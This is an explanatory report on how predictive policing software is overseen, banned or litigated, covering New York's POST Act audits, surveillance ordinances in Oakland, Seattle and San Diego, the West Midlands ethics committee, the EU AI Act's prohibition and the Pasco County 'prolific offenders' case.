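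Members of New York City's task force eventually reviewed four examples, one of them from the police. Their November 2019 report recommended a central office to guide agencies but made no finding about any particular tool. Meredith Whittaker, a member from the AI Now Institute, said it "could have been written without a task force convened", according to WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses*. The mayor then created a post to oversee the city's algorithms, but Human Rights Watch (2019) noted that the new oversight exempted police investigative tools.

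### The POST Act

The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which the council passed in June 2020, applies specifically to the NYPD. It works in four steps:

1. The police publish a draft "impact and use policy" for each surveillance technology. The drafts for tools already in use were due by 11 January 2021, and a draft for a new tool is due at least 90 days before police use it.
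2. The public has 45 days to comment.
3. The police consider the comments and publish a final policy within another 45 days.
4. Each year the inspector general for the NYPD, who works within the city's Department of Investigation, audits whether police follow the policies, reports suspected violations and recommends changes.

A policy must describe what the technology can do, the rules and limits on its use, how long police keep the data, who else can access the data, and any potential unequal effects. The police must consider comments but don't have to follow them, and the act does not give the council a vote on the technology.

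The act may not cover crime forecasting. It defines surveillance technology as equipment or software that can collect or process "audio, video, location, thermal, biometric, or similar information", which clearly includes a camera network. A program that ranks map boxes does process the locations of crimes, but a department could argue that "location" in the definition means the locations of people.

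### What the reviews found

The first review is attached to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022). The inspector general found that the police had largely complied with the duty to publish, but that their 36 policies were too vague for the audit that the same law required. Many used identical wording and were unclear about how long police would keep data or which agencies could receive them, which makes violations hard to identify.

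The police had also put several technologies under one policy, arguing that the tools worked in similar ways and that the act did not require an inventory. The inspector general disagreed. The police had a stronger legal defence on unequal effects, because the act covered the effects of the *policy*, not those of the technology. Only five policies also discussed the technology itself.

In May 2024 the second review examined five technologies that police had introduced the year before, including a robot dog and a GPS tracker. The police had written no new policies for them. They had added four to existing policies, without all the information the act required, and relied on an older policy for the robot dog. People at a council hearing in February 2025 still complained that policies were vague and that technologies were grouped together, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent reports and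 ongoing challenges in NYPD's compliance with the POST Act* (2025).

The third review, in December 2024, checked how police used drones. amNewYork reported that the department had flown more of them without following its own supervision procedure. The audits are meant to find such lapses, and reviewers could identify this one because the drone policy set out a procedure specific enough to check against. None of the three reviews looked closely at crime forecasting.

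The council amended the act in May 2025 to require a policy for every new and distinct surveillance technology. In February 2026 the police rewrote all their policies. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) records how this affected the 15 recommendations from the first review, at least nine of which the police had rejected. After the rewrite, the inspector general counted three of the rejected recommendations as implemented, three as partly implemented and two as accepted in principle. Six of the 15 were fully implemented by April 2026.

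The police had resisted some of these changes for more than three years, then made them within nine months of the amendment. A precise legal duty seems to have worked better than repeated recommendations. But the improvement so far is in the documents, and only further audits can show whether officers follow them.

The policies had also left out much about purchasing. In November 2025 the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, published hundreds of pages of previously secret surveillance contracts. Powelson (2025) reports in *Secretive NYPD surveillance tech purchases made public* that the police had spent millions of dollars through an opaque "special expense budget".

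### Britain's register

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing descriptions of algorithmic tools online. Each record has a short summary for general readers, followed by details of the tool's owner, purpose, data, model, human oversight and risks. Central government departments and some other national bodies have to file records for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. When the government made filing compulsory, it did not include local police forces, though they can file voluntarily. Hampshire and Thames Valley police, for example, filed an early record for a tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse.

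In 2026 Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, mapped more than 70 police AI tools, far more than forces had put on the register. Not all police AI forecasts crime, so the gap for predictive policing alone may be smaller. Filing is voluntary, and forces with weak or unpopular tools have the most reason not to file. A resident who finds no record therefore can't tell whether the local force has no predictive policing tool or has one it chose not to register.

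The table shows what each approach offers on the four kinds of information.

| Approach | Existence | Inputs | Method | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan Center lawsuit | Yes | Types of data, but not the data | Developer's notes, but not the code | A few past forecasts |
| New York task force | Four examples for members | No general duty | No general duty | No |
| POST Act | Yes, if the tool counts as surveillance | General description | Capabilities and rules for use | Only what the inspector general reports |
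| British standard | Yes, if the body files a record | Description | Description | Test figures at most |

None of them reliably gives the public the forecasts together with records of patrols and stops.

### Would disclosure help offenders?

When council members first proposed the POST Act in 2017, NYPD officials said it would "help criminals and terrorists". This is a weak argument against disclosing that a tool exists and what types of data it uses, because a burglar who learns that police forecast burglary from three years of complaints still does not know which streets they will patrol on a given night.

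The argument is more serious for the full method, because a skilled person with the exact weights could try to reproduce the map, as the police told Jaffe. But they would also need crime data as recent as the department's, and the map would show only where the software recommended patrols. Los Angeles officers spent little time in the boxes, so the map would have been a poor guide to where they were. PredPol's developers published their basic formula in 2015, and Los Angeles police were still using the product in 2019. A department that considers the weights too sensitive to publish can still show them to an auditor in confidence.

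Today's forecasts are the most useful to an offender, so police have a good reason to withhold them. Old forecasts carry less risk, but they can still reveal some current targets. PredPol's boxes changed little from day to day in the Los Angeles trial, so some boxes on a map from six months ago may still be on today's. However, those are mostly places with a long record of crime, which anyone can find from published crime figures. The Brennan Center asked only for forecasts at least six months old. A disclosure law could set the same delay, provided it also required police to save the forecasts.

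## Community approval and ethics committees

New York's law made the police publish policies but gave elected officials no vote on the technology. Some other U.S. cities and counties have passed surveillance ordinances, which require public reports and approval from elected officials before police acquire or use surveillance technology. Santa Clara County, California, passed one in June 2016, and the ACLU drafted a model law the same year. In the West Midlands of England, police instead submit data projects to a committee of outside advisers.

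### The model ordinance

The current version, the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), sets out this procedure:

1. The police write an impact report, which explains how the technology works, where they would use it, what it costs and how it might harm civil rights. They also write a use policy with rules on permitted uses, data storage, sharing and oversight.
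2. The city posts both documents online for at least 21 days.
3. The council holds a public hearing.
4. The council votes, and can ask for changes first.
5. Each year the police report on how and where they used the technology, complaints, breaches of the policy, costs and any unequal effects. They then hold a public meeting.
6. If the technology no longer meets the standard for approval, the council must end its use or change the policy.

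Police need the council's approval before they apply for a grant or accept a gift, so the law would cover free software like Palantir's in New Orleans. They have 120 days to submit technology they already use, and must stop using it if the council has not approved it within another 180 days.

Anyone can sue over a violation, and if they win, the court must order the city to pay their legal costs. Police must delete data they collected unlawfully, and prosecutors cannot use it as evidence. A person who knowingly breaks the law can be fined up to $2,500.

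The procedure was designed for devices such as cameras and requires little information about whether a forecast is accurate. The council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, but the impact report does not have to include any test results. An early draft published by the ACLU of Michigan required police to consider the effects of "biased algorithms" and any bias in the databases a tool used to identify people. The 2024 version has neither passage, so a council considering a forecasting tool would have to ask about bias on its own initiative.

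The model also forbids approval of any technology with a "disparate impact", which it defines as a harm that falls more heavily on one group than on "similarly situated" people outside it. Most crime maps lead police to patrol some groups' neighbourhoods more than others'. Whether a council could approve one would depend on whether it considered people in high-crime and low-crime areas similarly situated. Auditors face the same choice about whom to compare when they measure disparity.

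### Whether forecasting software counts

The model law covers software that can process "location", "behavioral" or similar information that someone could link to a specific person or group. It lists predictive policing software as an example, but only as a type of software that analyses data from surveillance technology. PredPol made its forecasts from crime reports, so a department could argue that the model law did not cover it, as it could with New York's law. Campaigners could reply that the address of a burglary is location information that identifies the victim.

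Chicago's scores would be harder to exclude because the police matched them to named people. The word "behavioral", added after the early draft, strengthens the case for covering scores based on someone's criminal record.

Davis, a small city in California, avoids the problem. The City of Davis' *Surveillance Technology* explains that the city's ordinance covers software designed to "forecast criminal activity or criminality".

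| Type of tool | ACLU model | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Place forecasts from victims' reports | Open to dispute | Covered |
| Risk scores for named people | Probably covered | Covered |
| Forecasts using licence plate or camera data | Covered | Covered |

### How often councils say no

The ACLU has counted 24 places with an ordinance of this kind. Nobody appears to have published a study of how often their councils refuse or amend requests. The model law would make this easy to find out, because it requires each council to publish every year how many requests it received, approved, rejected and sent back for changes.

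The nearest thing to a study is *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, by the legal scholar Mailyn Fidler (2020). She found active oversight in seven of the 14 places and none in four. Two laws were too new to judge, and she could not verify what had happened in Nashville. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had gone furthest, approving purchases or policies, requiring revisions and completing annual reports. Seattle had approved technologies and started annual reporting, while Cambridge, Berkeley and San Francisco had only reached the reporting stage. Councils in at least three places had therefore made police change something, but Fidler does not say how many changes or refusals there were.

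Even a full count of votes would miss requests that police dropped. The campaign group Restore the Fourth records in *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* that police in Somerville, Massachusetts, withdrew two requests. In Oakland, the Chamber of Commerce planned a $75,000 grant for cameras in Chinatown that would share footage with police. The proposal was withdrawn after the city's privacy commission indicated that it would not support the plan, and the money went to street lighting. A low refusal rate could mean that a council approves everything or that police ask only for what they expect to get.

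Fidler also found that only eight of the 14 places let residents sue, usually on narrower terms than the model law. Just three banned nondisclosure agreements with vendors, a serious gap for forecasting software because some vendors had requested gag clauses.

### Licence plate readers in Oakland

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of a fight over a plan to link more than 700 cameras and other devices across the city. It has nine unpaid members, whom the mayor appoints and the council confirms. The commission reviews each technology and advises the council, which decides.

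In March 2019 the commission began reviewing the police department's licence plate readers, cameras that record the number plate, time and place of every passing car. In February 2021 it recommended that the council ban police from using the readers for two years. The police had not carried out regular audits, documented requests to share the data or given the council annual reports.

The commission also tested the department's reasons for storing the data for two years. It studied emails that police had offered as justification and found that most searches took place within 48 hours of the camera recording the plate. It found only one case in which a plate reader had been instrumental in solving a crime.

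But the commission could not act on what it found. In September 2021 its chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city for failing to follow the ordinance, and police kept using the readers while the case was pending. Hofer complained that the commissioners had no access to the raw data, which an inspector general would have been able to see, and so could not check what police told them.

The commission had more success with forecasting. In 2020, while reviewing a product for analysing crime reports, it found that the product included a predictive policing function. It proposed an amendment that became Oakland's ban on predictive policing. The detailed review mattered because a resident reading a list of the department's software might never have noticed the function.

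### Seattle's missing algorithms

Seattle passed its first surveillance law in 2013, but the police later acquired software for monitoring social media without telling the city council. The council replaced that law with a stronger one, *CB 118930* (2017).

Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, studied how the Seattle law worked, along with efforts in five other cities. They identified a "definitional gap" between surveillance technology and algorithmic systems. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) reports that Seattle staff did not count any of the city's surveillance technologies as algorithmic, although several relied on machine learning.

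The law had focused reviewers on what a device collects, such as pictures of cars, rather than on how software interprets them. Reviewers could therefore cover privacy thoroughly without checking how often the software was wrong. Place-based forecasting, by contrast, is obviously algorithmic, but officials could decide that it isn't surveillance.

Seattle city staff decide whether a technology counts as surveillance technology before the council sees anything. In the third quarter of 2025, they reviewed 67 technologies and projects, judged one to be surveillance technology and found it exempt, according to Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Third Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025). The department's *Q2 2026 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) lists fourteen surveillance technologies that an existing impact report or exclusion already covered.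 These figures show how much depends on staff screening, but they do not prove that staff are too lenient, because much of what a city buys is ordinary office software.

Seattle's city council has approved all five groups of impact reports listed in the city's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register*. A seven-seat working group advises the council on civil liberties, and at least five of the seats are reserved for organisations that represent heavily surveilled communities. By early 2022 three seats were empty. Unlike the ACLU model, Seattle's law sets no standard that a technology must meet, so it is hard for the working group to argue that the council should have refused a technology it approved.

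In the South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), residents said the city had ignored years of comments. One concern was that police could combine approved tools with each other or with predictive policing software. Approving each tool separately does not address this, and the council did not ban such combinations. Later, when the city proposed street cameras and software for a real-time crime centre, the ACLU of Washington told The Urbanist that the city was rushing the plan through without fully considering the working group's review.

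### How San Diego loosened its law

San Diego's ordinance began with a public dispute over more than 3,000 "smart" streetlights that turned out to contain cameras. Residents and community groups worked on the text for about two years. In June 2022 the police asked for late changes, and the council voted 5 to 4 to amend it, according to the San Diego Reader's *San Diego slows down streetlight*.

Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech* describes two of the changes. One exempted city employees working on behalf of federal agencies such as the FBI, and the other capped the legal fees that residents could recover if they sued the city. Few residents could afford such a case themselves, and lawyers are less likely to take one if the city won't cover their full fees when they win. Police could also use technology in emergencies ("exigent circumstances") before the council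 had approved it.

The council adopted the ordinance later in 2022. After it took effect, the council voted to remove many of its disclosure requirements, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported. A council that can approve technology can also weaken the law that requires police to seek approval. The people harmed by this may find it hard to object, because they will know less about what police are using.

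### The West Midlands committee

The West Midlands police and their elected commissioner, who oversees the force, set up a committee to give non-binding advice on data analysis and AI. According to *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study based partly on 26 interviews, the committee's members come from universities, industry, public bodies, charities and policing. The committee has met at least quarterly since 2019. It examines projects at every stage from first idea to working tool, and the commissioner's office publishes its papers and minutes.

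In November 2019 the committee considered a model called Most Serious Violence, which was meant to identify people likely to commit their first violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. It was part of the National Data Analytics Solution, a project whose partners were eight police forces and the National Crime Agency. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Briefing Note NDAS MSV* (2019) described the model as nearly ready for operational use.

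In early 2020 the project team disclosed a coding error in how it had defined the model's training data. The team had claimed that up to 75% of the people the model flagged would go on to offend, but the true figure was much lower. It concluded that it could not predict first offences of this kind with the data it had. The team proposed to continue developing the model in a different form, but in July the committee unanimously refused to support this. Police never used the model operationally.

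Predicting who will commit these offences is difficult because so few people do. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 people known to the police will offend in this way within two years. If a model flags 1,000 people and 100 of them are future offenders, it has found 50 times as many as random selection would, but it is still wrong about 900 people. It might be reasonable to invite people on such a list to a youth programme, but it would not be reasonable to stop them repeatedly.

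The committee played a limited part in stopping the violence model. The project's own staff found the error, and the original model had already failed by the time the committee refused its support, so the committee did not have to reject an accurate model that police badly wanted to use. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2021), the committee supported putting another of the project's tools, on modern slavery, into operation. The same briefing lists the violence model as paused.

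The committee still had the clear advantage of examining the model before anyone's name reached an officer, whereas police and council staff in Bristol had used two risk models for years before closing them. Publication also helped by letting outsiders learn about the error. Members pressed the team on matters other than accuracy, too. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Responses and Advice* (2020), the team agreed that it needed to consult the public, especially about the violence model, but expected to wait until the pandemic eased.

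The committee had no authority over the other forces in the project and no legal power to stop West Midlands Police. It also could not settle whether police should try to predict violence at all. In 2023 the force brought the committee a new analysis, *Serious Violence Precursors*, which aimed to identify events that lead people into serious violence. By December 2025 the force was using four machine learning models.

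### Who should decide

Reformers want residents and their representatives to decide before police buy a tool, because it is harder to remove one that officers already rely on. The ACLU also worries that police with smaller budgets will replace officers with cheaper surveillance. EFF argues that a vote is not enough without a strict standard for approval, an annual review and a right to sue. The experience of Seattle and San Diego supports this argument. Both city councils had a vote, but Seattle's law set no standard for approval, and San Diego's capped the cost of being sued.

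Police leaders fear that these steps will delay tools they need. The ACLU model now requires 21 days of publication, whereas the early draft required 45 days between submission and hearing. Three weeks is a short wait for software that a department may use for years, and crime forecasting is rarely an emergency purchase. Oakland's review of licence plate readers took far longer, but police kept using the readers throughout, so the delay had little effect on them. New York University's Policing Project has drafted a simpler alternative, the *Authorized Policing Technology (APT) Act*, in the hope that more places will adopt it.

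Some opposition is about control as well as speed. Lawfare reported that the mayor's office in St. Louis responded to a proposed ordinance by insisting that accountability for surveillance should rest with the mayor. But police do not always resist. The Appeal reported that the police commissioner in Cambridge, Massachusetts, backed the city's ordinance after two years of consultation and negotiation.

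The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, whose campaign led to the Los Angeles inspector general's review, thinks that oversight strengthens surveillance. In *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020), it argues that police set the agenda at public hearings, which draw opponents into a process they are likely to lose and let the police say afterwards that the community approved. It also argues that advisory boards tend to represent people who benefit from policing rather than those whom police watch most. The coalition would rather organise residents to demand bans, and says it forced the ACLU and its partners to withdraw a proposed ordinance in Los Angeles in 2017.

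Seattle's record fits this argument fairly well, since the council approved every group of reports and residents felt ignored. Oakland's record does not fit, because the review process there uncovered a forecasting function and led to a ban, which is what the coalition wants. The law review article *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, which also advocates abolishing police surveillance, concludes that the ordinances have serious weaknesses but can still help campaigners reach that goal. Finding out whether ordinances lead to more surveillance overall would require comparing similar cities with and without them, and nobody seems to have done this.

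The two camps agree about some oversight bodies. When the LAPD proposed its own community advisory board on police technology, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and more than two dozen other groups publicly rejected it. The coalition's *Letters & Statements* lists the ACLU of Southern California among them.

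## Bans, legal limits and lawsuits

A few American cities have gone beyond requiring approval for predictive policing and banned it. The European Union has banned one form of person-based forecasting, and residents of a Florida county challenged another under the US Constitution. The exact wording of each measure determines what it stops.

### City bans and their exceptions

Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing when its council voted on 23 June 2020. Nearly 400 residents had signed an ACLU petition for the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). The broadcaster KQED reported that the police department had already dropped predictive policing in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief. Mills supported banning the technology until it had been "peer reviewed and scientifically proven".

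The city's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) contains a similar condition. City departments may not obtain, keep, access or use predictive policing software unless the council approves it by resolution. The council must first find that the software "meets scientifically validated and peer reviewed research", protects everyone's civil rights and liberties, and "will not perpetuate bias". PredPol's developers could have offered their published Los Angeles trial as evidence for the first finding. The last finding is much harder to make, because a study that measures bias in one place and period can't guarantee that none will appear later.

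The Santa Cruz definition covers any software used to predict "information or trends about crime", including who will commit it, whom it will affect and where it will happen. It has no exception for maps of past crime, so an analyst who used such a map to choose next week's patrols might break the law. Residents can sue to stop a violation, but only after giving the city 90 days to correct it, and the ordinance does not provide for damages. The chapter in the city code lists no later amendment.

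The New Orleans City Council banned predictive policing in December 2020 by a vote of 6 to 1. The ordinance also banned facial recognition, devices that imitate phone masts to intercept calls, and software that tracks people by features such as clothing. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, the predictive policing ban covers software that predicts offenders, victims, or the places and frequency of future crime. It exempts software that collects or displays historic crime statistics "for informational purposes". The Lens could not establish whether the ban covered a Motorola forecasting product and the mayor's programme for identifying high-risk residents, both of which critics had called predictive policing.

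In February 2022 the mayor of New Orleans, LaToya Cantrell, backed a change to the city's ban that appeared to let police use forecasting to locate suspects in some serious crimes, according to The Lens' *Mayor Cantrell moves to reverse bans on facial recognition, predictive policing* (2022). The city then had 145 murders in six months. In July the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request facial recognition searches and use the phone devices again, but it kept the ban on predictive policing, according to Myers in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*.

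Even a clear ban can fail if outsiders run the banned technology and send police the results. A private camera network in New Orleans sent officers live facial recognition alerts until the police superintendent paused them in April 2025. The campaign group MediaJustice says in *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2025) that the alerts broke a 2022 city policy. The superintendent then asked the city council to loosen the rules, and in September the council delayed a decision, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). A vendor could likewise email crime forecasts to officers whose department is banned from producing them.

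Oakland's ban tries to close this gap. It grew out of the city privacy commission's review of a crime analysis product. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) forbids the city to request or use predictive policing technology or information from it. Staff who receive an unrequested forecast must report what happened and destroy the forecast, unless the law requires them to keep it as evidence in a defendant's favour. The ban covers algorithms that use existing data to predict high-risk places or times, or people "likely to be connected to a crime". The council cannot approve an exception without changing the law.

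Oakland also allows stronger lawsuits than Santa Cruz. If the city unlawfully subjects someone to surveillance technology, that person can claim at least $1,000, or $100 a day if that is more, and the city must pay their legal costs if they win. Someone with a risk score could use this provision fairly easily, but someone who merely lives in an area where the software forecasts crime might struggle to show that it had been used on them personally.

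However, Oakland exempts algorithms "used solely to visualize, chart, or map past criminal activity". This is a large exception, since a one-year average of crimes in each cell found violent hot spots in Pittsburgh about as well as more complicated methods did. An Oakland commander could send patrols to the blocks with the most robberies last year, using software that only maps past crime. The ordinance's stated reason for the ban is that predictive tools use arrest data, which can carry racist patterns of policing into forecasts. But the ordinance allows maps of arrests and bans forecasts even if they use only victims' reports.

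### What the EU prohibits

The EU's ban is much narrower. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits a system when three conditions are all met:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
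3. It does so "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. The Act's examples of personal characteristics include nationality, address, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

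*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets these words. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. Each case needs its own assessment. The table applies the guidelines to three hypothetical tools.

| Invented tool | Predicts a person's offending? | Based solely on profiling or traits? | Likely result |
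|---|---|---|---|
| A map ranking streets by burglary risk | No | Does not arise | Not prohibited |
| A score ranking residents for home visits, with no crime under investigation | Yes | Yes | Prohibited |
| A score used on a man whom evidence already links to a robbery | Yes | No | Not prohibited, but high-risk |

The map is outside the ban because it doesn't assess individuals. That would change if police used its results to score each resident, so that living on a high-risk street raised someone's score. The European Commission would then treat the whole system as person-based.

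Suppose the second tool scores residents by age, address and friends' police records, and officers visit the hundred people with the highest scores. The Commission considers a similar system likely to be prohibited, in which police score children partly by the risk levels of their siblings and friends, then monitor them. Having an officer approve each name would probably not exempt the tool from the ban, because anything added to the profile has to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

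In the third case, detectives already have camera footage of the man's car leaving the robbery and messages in which he offers the stolen goods for sale. They use the score to help decide how to continue the investigation. The order matters because if police had first used the score to pick him out of a database and then looked for evidence, the profile would have been their only basis for the first step.

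Criminal records are a harder problem. The exception requires facts linked to the crime under assessment, and an old arrest is weak evidence that someone has committed a new one. A police force with a score like Chicago's could still argue that the score is based on facts, because an arrest is a verifiable event. The Commission does accept past offences as part of the basis for a decision on a prisoner's early release, where a person reviews them with other evidence. A court may have to decide how far that reasoning extends to people whom the police only want to watch.

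The prohibition also leaves gaps. It covers only AI systems, so a checklist that analysts add up by hand, like the one in Operation LASER, would probably fall outside it. It applies to assessments of a person's risk of committing a crime, so tools that assess the risk of becoming a victim are not covered. Systems used exclusively for national security are exempt from the whole Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system sold for both national security and policing must still comply, but that the guidelines do not explain how to distinguish the two purposes.

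### Duties that start later

Police tools that predict a person's offending without relying solely on profiling or traits count as "high-risk" under the Act. The people who oversee such a tool must have the training and authority to question its output and stop using it if it fails. OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year, shows the need for this oversight. An investigation found that it had misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and the justice ministry told the service to correct it or stop using it.

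The forum also states that any system not covered by the prohibition is high-risk. This seems too broad, because the category the Commission cites covers risk assessments of people. Most predictive policing systems are maps that rank only streets, and these appear to be neither prohibited nor high-risk under that category.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Lewis Silkin lists law enforcement among the areas affected (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by the new date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force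 could therefore use an unmodified scoring tool from before the new date until 2 August 2030 without meeting these duties.

### Proposals in Washington and Westminster

The United States has no federal law like Article 5(1)(d). On 24 January 2024 seven members of Congress wrote to the Justice Department, which had paid for programmes such as LASER. Thomas (2024) reports in *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* that they asked it to stop funding predictive policing until it could ensure that police would not use the systems in discriminatory ways. They also asked for an audit of all the grants it had made. The letter was not binding. Representative Mark Takano had introduced a bill on the testing and transparency of forensic algorithms in three successive Congresses, but it had not passed.

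Federal rules on the government's own use of AI do not cover local police, so regulating them falls to states and cities. Watford (2026) reports in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that state legislatures were still developing rules for police AI in June 2026. For most departments, the legal limits in practice are therefore the Constitution and any local ordinance.

In Britain, 17 civil society groups called for a ban on predictive policing in June 2024. A year later the Green MP Siân Berry proposed adding such a ban to the Crime and Policing Bill, but the House of Commons passed the bill without it.

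Campaigners disagree about how much to prohibit. Amnesty wants a ban on AI risk profiling, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). Liberty's petition would allow tools that pass independent tests, but would require police to notify anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision and give them enough information to challenge it. Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* asks residents to press their local councillors for bans. English councils do not run the police, but they can refuse to supply data for risk scores like those that Bristol council's data helped to build.

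### Why a forecast is not grounds for a stop

A place-based forecast cannot provide the reasonable suspicion that the Fourth Amendment requires for a stop, because it contains no facts about any particular person. Even if the software correctly predicted a robbery on a certain block, the prediction would not give an officer a reason to suspect one pedestrian there over another.

Person-based forecasts usually estimate what someone may do over months or years, but a stop requires suspicion of a crime that has happened, is happening or is about to happen. These forecasts are also likely to be wrong about most of the people they flag if the crime is as rare as the first violent offences that the West Midlands model tried to predict.

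The law is less clear when an officer combines a forecast with other facts. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop but can count alongside other facts, such as running from the police. An officer could cite a forecast box as a high-crime area. If courts accept this without checking how accurate the forecast is, people in those boxes could lose some protection against stops because of software whose forecasts for a given shift are nearly always wrong.

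Federal agencies are already testing these limits. Laperruque's *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026) describes a Border Patrol programme that scans licence plate records and flags cars with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to pull over. Department of Homeland Security teams also choose people to stop based on their financial activity, a practice that Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026) criticises.

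Laperruque argues that an AI flag must not replace evidence. He also notes that the real reason for several of these stops emerged only when drivers asked questions or cases reached court. This may be the greatest weakness of relying on the Constitution, because a driver who is told the stop was for a broken tail light may never learn that there was a forecast to challenge.

### Pasco County's "prolific offenders"

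The most important American lawsuit over person-based forecasting concerned Intelligence-Led Policing, a programme that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, ran from 2013 to 2022 under Sheriff Chris Nocco. The office designated some residents as "prolific offenders" likely to commit more crimes, and deputies repeatedly visited their homes to check on them. The plaintiffs' lawyers described the method as a crude algorithm and "a glorified Excel spreadsheet".

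In *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation, McGrory and Bedi (2020) found that the programme had caught up almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. A former deputy described the instructions as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." Deputies made more than 12,500 checks from September 2015, according to dispatch logs cited in the Center for Health Journalism's *Targeted, Part One*. They went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about five months, although he already had a probation officer. They also looked for him at his mother's workplace, a friend's house and his gym. Some deputies acknowledged that he was staying out of trouble, but said they had to keep checking because he was a target.

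The sheriff's office replied that the programme had reduced property crime since 2011, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*. A county-wide fall in property crime does not show that the programme caused it or that the visits were lawful.

Four residents sued on 10 March 2021, with lawyers from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. Some had been targets of the programme and others were parents of targets. They argued that it violated the First Amendment's protection of family association, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. In March 2022, the court dismissed a further claim that the programme denied them equal protection. It reasoned that the targets were not a group with special legal protection and that there was no fundamental right "to be free from arrest",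 as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco* records.

The lawsuit uncovered evidence that residents could not have obtained on their own. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the Institute for Justice, quotes a deputy's email that described the aim as getting targets "to move away or go to prison". A colleague listed helping to evict people from 13 addresses as his main achievement of the year, and his supervisor praised him. Deputies issued citations for long grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets. In one video, they knocked on a man's window late at night and told him to come out so they could cite him. In another, a deputy told a woman that they were citing her because her son was on the list.

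The sheriff's lawyers argued that the plaintiffs had picked a handful of bad incidents from hundreds of contacts, and that no official policy had caused any violation. By 2022 the office had phased out the designation. Both sides asked the court to decide the case without a trial. In *Taylor v. Nocco* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but left for trial whether deputies had applied them unconstitutionally to the four plaintiffs.

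The parties settled in December 2024, just before trial. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the plaintiffs received $105,000 and paid their own legal costs. The agreement states that the checks on their homes, including visits at night, went beyond the right that any member of the public has to knock on a door. It also acknowledges that the checks interfered with their family relationships and liberty. The sheriff said he had ended the programme and promised not to return to a substantially similar one, and the court kept the power to enforce this.

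The agreement states that the sheriff "denies liability", so Wilson slightly overstated it in announcing that the sheriff had admitted violating the Constitution. The agreement also sets no precedent for other courts. The promise covers designating people as prolific offenders and repeatedly visiting them without suspicion, so it may not prevent the office from keeping a list for another purpose. The case is strong evidence of what a list can lead to, but no judge ruled that making one is unlawful.

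### Bans or regulation

A ban on algorithms would have protected the families in Pasco County only if the sheriff's spreadsheet counted as an algorithm, and deputies could have made the same visits using a handwritten list. A rule against repeated visits without suspicion would have protected these families however the sheriff chose his targets.

A common objection to bans is that police will go back to using their own judgement, which may be just as biased and harder to examine. Software can save every forecast for auditors to test, while a sergeant who sends officers to a street he considers bad may leave no record of why. This helps only if police keep the records and let others see them, and New York's police did not save most of their forecasts. A city that bans forecasting can also require commanders to log where they send patrols and why, which would make their judgement easier to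 examine.

Regulation lets police keep a tool that works, but someone has to enforce the rules, often against the wishes of the police. The EU's prohibition took effect in February 2025, but its requirements for high-risk systems will not apply to some existing police tools until 2030. There is so little evidence that forecasts outperform a simple crime map that a city that bans them is unlikely to lose much protection from crime.

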